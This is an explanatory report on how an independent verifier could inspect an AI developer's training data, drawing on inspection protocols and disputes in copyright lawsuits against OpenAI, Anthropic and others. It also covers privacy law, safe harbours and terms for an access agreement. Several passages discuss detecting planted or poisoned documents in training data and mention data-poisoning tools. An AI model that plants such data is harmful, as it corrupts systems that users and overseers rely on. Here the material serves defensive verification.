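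The verifier can estimate how common something is in the training data from a random sample. Statisticians often calculate the sample size with Cochran's formula, *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*e*², where *p* is the expected share of documents that contain it, *e* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If about one document in 10,000 contains a home address, the verifier would need to sample some 3.8 million documents to measure that share to within one in 100,000. In a lawsuit by music publishers, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025, on Midpage), a federal judge used the formula to size a sample of conversations with Claude.

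Sampling is a poor way to find planted documents. If an attacker had hidden 250 of them among the 10 billion, a random sample of one million would miss them all about 97.5 percent of the time. The verifier would have to search the whole collection for suspicious patterns, such as near-identical pages on unrelated websites, and then read the matching documents.

The verifier can check the developer's account of its sources by searching the data for works that should not be there. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors, expert evidence showed that Anthropic held five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* in two pirate libraries, according to the *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Testing a model from outside gives weaker evidence. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes a test of whether OpenAI's models recognised passages from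 34 of its books, but the test could not show how OpenAI might have obtained them.

A developer could also show the verifier a cleaned-up copy of the data. To make this harder, the agreement could require the developer to record a hash of every data file when training begins. The verifier would still need the training code and logs, because a hash identifies a file but does not prove that the developer trained the model on it.

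### Data that belong to other people

A developer can share licensed data only as far as the supplier allows. If a news agency licensed its archive solely for training, showing the archive to a verifier could breach that licence. The licence itself may also be confidential. In *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, authors suing OpenAI wanted Reuters' agreement with Meta as evidence of a market for training data. For future data, the simplest solution is to write a right of inspection into every supply contract. For existing data, the developer would have to ask each supplier for permission or tell the verifier what it is withholding.

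Most scraped web pages have no supply contract, so access to them depends on copyright law. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* points out that two federal judges found in 2025 that training was fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the question remains open in the consolidated case against OpenAI, where publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling in November. Even a complete victory for OpenAI would not decide whether a developer may give a verifier a copy of the data. Searching the developer's existing copy carries less risk because it creates fewer new copies.

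The defence rules require the contractor to clear third-party copyright in advance. Under clause 252.227-7989, a contractor may not put someone else's copyrighted material in the technical data or software it delivers unless it has obtained a suitable licence for the government or the contracting officer approves in writing. The small company in the drone case could get licences for the three or four outside libraries in its navigation module, but nobody could get them for 10 billion documents. The contracting officer's approval would not help much, because the officer cannot license a novelist's work to the government. The clause may not even cover novels, which are probably neither technical data nor software, but the novelist's copyright applies either way. Since the clause restricts only delivery, it would not stop a verifier from inspecting data that stay with the developer.

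Privacy law also limits what a developer can show a verifier. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the developer needs a legal basis for letting a verifier read personal data and should reveal no more than the review requires. US privacy law is less unified, but courts have weighed similar concerns. When the New York Times and other publishers asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York decided that OpenAI had not explained why a protective order and the removal of identifying details would fail to protect its users. A protective order is a court order limiting who may see confidential evidence and how they may use it.

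Removing identifying details can also ruin the evidence. According to the publishers' motion for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the company used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in those conversations, and the judge called the result "unusable". That was about a thousand redactions per conversation. An access agreement could avoid this by letting the verifier search the original text on secured machines and redacting only the passages that leave those machines.

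### Inspection rooms in the copyright lawsuits

The closest working precedent for inspecting training data comes from the copyright suits against OpenAI. Futurism reported that in September 2024, OpenAI and lawyers for Sarah Silverman and other authors agreed on terms for viewing its training data, the first time the company had let an outside party do so. A magistrate judge adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Reviewers would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no network connection. They could take notes but not copy training data into them, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024).

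Anthropic and the authors in *Bartz* agreed on similar terms in February 2025. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is detailed enough for a verifier to use as a first draft:

- Inspections take place at Anthropic's San Francisco offices or another secure location it chooses, from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on business days. After the first visit, reviewers give five business days' notice.
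- The computer is offline and holds a directory of the data, the programming language Python and some standard analysis tools. Reviewers can ask for more software, at their own expense, five days in advance.
- Anthropic learns each reviewer's name three days before the first visit. Reviewers sign an NDA, show photo identification and sign a log each day.
- Nobody may bring a phone, camera or storage device. Anthropic can supply a separate computer for notes, which may name files but not reproduce their contents.
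- Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent recording, copying or transmission, and its lawyers should not read the notes.

To take an extract away, reviewers save it in a special folder with its file name and location. Anthropic then has five business days to hand it over or object. If Anthropic objects, the two sides have three business days to discuss it, and then the reviewers can go to court. Reviewers who asked for an extract on Monday 1 March 2027 might have to wait until 11 March to do so.

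That is tolerable in a lawsuit that lasts for years, but it could use up much of a six-week safety review. A verifier working under a contract would also have no judge already assigned. The access agreement should name a neutral expert who can rule on extracts within a day or two.

### Disputes over the room and the search tools

The news publishers' inspection of OpenAI's data shows how much can go wrong even when a judge supervises the process. The News Plaintiffs say they had to work in a "sandbox" in a single room in San Francisco and had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They allege that OpenAI refused to install some software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running.

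On 14 November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes the publishers' letter to the judge, which said they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional. OpenAI denies destroying any data. It says the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. It also says the Times only had to run its searches again. Whoever was at fault, a backup under the publishers' control would have saved them from redoing the work.

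The publishers' more serious allegation is that most of these searches were unnecessary. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it did not "currently have tools to search" its training datasets efficiently. The publishers say an OpenAI witness contradicted this in April 2026, six weeks after the main period for gathering evidence ended, and that OpenAI had already searched for their content. The public version of their motion blacks out much of the testimony, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the contradiction is. A verifier could guard against this problem by requiring the developer to disclose, before the review starts, which search tools it has and which relevant searches it has already run.

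The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. These were records of ChatGPT's use, not training data, but the same thing could happen with training data. If the deleted documents differ from the rest, replacing them makes the sample misleading. The verifier should choose the sample itself and receive a list of anything missing.

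### Who may look, and at how much

Courts have also had to decide which experts a developer can bar from seeing its confidential material. Artists suing the image-generator company Stability AI and others wanted help from Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago computer scientist whose team makes Glaze and Nightshade, tools that alter images so that AI models trained on them learn the wrong things. A magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Zhao see the companies' source code and other highly confidential material (*Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao*, 2025). The judge accepted that Zhao would not intentionally misuse the material, but reasoned that it might still influence Zhao's later work, and that Zhao was in "functional competition" with the companies despite selling no rival product.

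The artists argued that few independent experts knew the field as well as Zhao. The judge answered that Zhao was not the only qualified expert, and pointed out that a former student of Zhao's was already an expert in a similar case against Google. A judge at the US District Court for the Northern District of California upheld the decision. Zhao could still testify, but without seeing the confidential material.

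The same reasoning could exclude some of the best people for a safety review, since researchers who build data-poisoning tools are well placed to recognise poisoned data. The defence rules disqualify a support contractor for its business ties but would not exclude a professor merely for publishing attacks. An access agreement for training data should follow them on this point. It could ask such a researcher to pause related work during the review, which Zhao had not agreed to do, or to design the searches for someone else to run.

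Courts have disagreed about how much data developers must provide. OpenAI offered the authors suing it only those documents in one GPT-4 training dataset that had at least 20,000 words. In January 2025, a judge ordered it to provide the full dataset under a new security protocol, because the shorter version could have hidden some of the copying, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In a case against Meta, a judge let authors find out whether their books were in fine-tuning data, but considered producing the raw data too burdensome for Meta. Midjourney, an image-generator company, had to produce only datasets from LAION, a public collection, under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025).

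These limits make sense for a lawsuit about particular works, but they could leave large gaps in a safety review. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI lawsuits, reported that the court in the music publishers' case barred questions about Anthropic's use of one pirate library, partly because Anthropic had stated that it did not train any commercial Claude model on it. A verifier checking the developer's account of its sources would need to test that kind of statement.

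### Findings that could lead to lawsuits

A developer has good reason to worry about where a verifier's findings will end up. In July 2025, a public order in *Bartz* discussed how Anthropic had downloaded files from a pirate library. Music publishers already suing Anthropic then asked to add a piracy claim to their case, saying they had learned of the copying from that order (Bloomberg Law, *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit*, 2025). They could not add it, so they filed a new suit in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim*, 2026). It covers more than 20,000 works and seeks over $3 billion (Fortune, 2026). By September, Anthropic faced five music copyright suits.

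The obvious protection is a promise to use the findings only for the review. The protective order in the publishers' first case already had such a limit, but the parties disagreed about what it meant. Anthropic argued in its *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion for Clarification of Protective Order* (2025) that lawyers need not forget what they have learned, but may not comb through confidential documents to prepare another lawsuit. It accused the publishers of treating its files as "a reference library for future matters". The publishers replied that Anthropic was trying to "immunize" itself.

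Anthropic had also refused to hand over a list of songs unless the publishers promised not to use it outside the case. *Order re Discovery Disputes; Setting Hearing* (Van Keulen, 2025) required Anthropic to produce the list without that promise. The judge noted that the existing order allowed the list to be used "only for prosecuting, defending or attempting to settle this litigation", and left the wider argument for later.

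A verifier's agreement should therefore define "use". It could let staff keep their general knowledge while forbidding them to give extracts to a claimant or search the data on a claimant's behalf. But a private contract cannot override a valid subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. It can at most require the verifier to tell the developer promptly so that the developer can object.

A developer might seek stronger protection by having its lawyers hire the verifier. The lawyers' communications with the verifier might then be privileged, meaning a court could not normally force anyone to reveal them. But privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a copyright owner could still demand the dataset. The developer's lawyers would also control what the verifier published, which would largely defeat the purpose of an independent review.

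Another answer is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish a developer for problems that a review uncovers. A legislature would have to grant it, or a regulator for its own enforcement, because the developer and the verifier cannot waive a novelist's right to sue. US aviation has a limited version. Pilots can report mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration does not use the reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

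All these protections could hide wrongdoing. *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean*, by Andrews, reports that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* obtained a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. If a verifier had found the pirated books first and a safe harbour had covered them, the plaintiffs might have received nothing, and a developer that knowingly used pirated books could have gained immunity by commissioning a review. A fair safe harbour would cover only problems that the developer had not known about and corrected promptly once they were found. It would reduce government penalties but leave victims free to sue using evidence from other sources. The agreement should also allow staff to report crimes and serious dangers to the authorities, as the defence whistleblower rules do.

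In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic promised to delete the works it had taken from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from them. This protects the authors, but a later verifier could no longer search those files. Before such a deletion, the developer should preserve a list of titles and file hashes, if the settlement allows it, so that a verifier can at least check what the collection contained.

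### Public summaries

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. Providers describe their public, licensed, scraped, user-supplied and synthetic data, and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

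California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Systems built for defence and available only to a federal entity are exempt, so a maintenance model made solely for the military would not need a summary.

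These summaries are useful to a verifier mainly as claims to check. The developer writes them, and they describe collections in general terms. If the developer had scraped five million domains, its EU summary would name 500,000 of them, and a small site full of planted documents would probably be among the other 4.5 million. A summary also doesn't show whether the data included a particular test question or a particular person's medical history.

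### Terms for the agreement

An agreement to inspect the maintenance model's training data would need to include:

- the datasets it covers, including fine-tuning data, with file hashes recorded when training began;
- a list of everything the developer is withholding because of a supplier's licence, copyright or privacy law;
- the verifier's right to search unredacted data on secured machines, choose its own samples and keep backups of its work there;
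- disclosure of the developer's search tools and earlier searches;
- grounds for rejecting a reviewer, and a neutral expert to settle disputes over people, software and extracts within two days;
- a definition of permitted use, prompt notice of subpoenas, and exceptions for reporting crimes and serious dangers;
- a period during which the developer must keep the data or, if it has to delete them, the hashes and search results.
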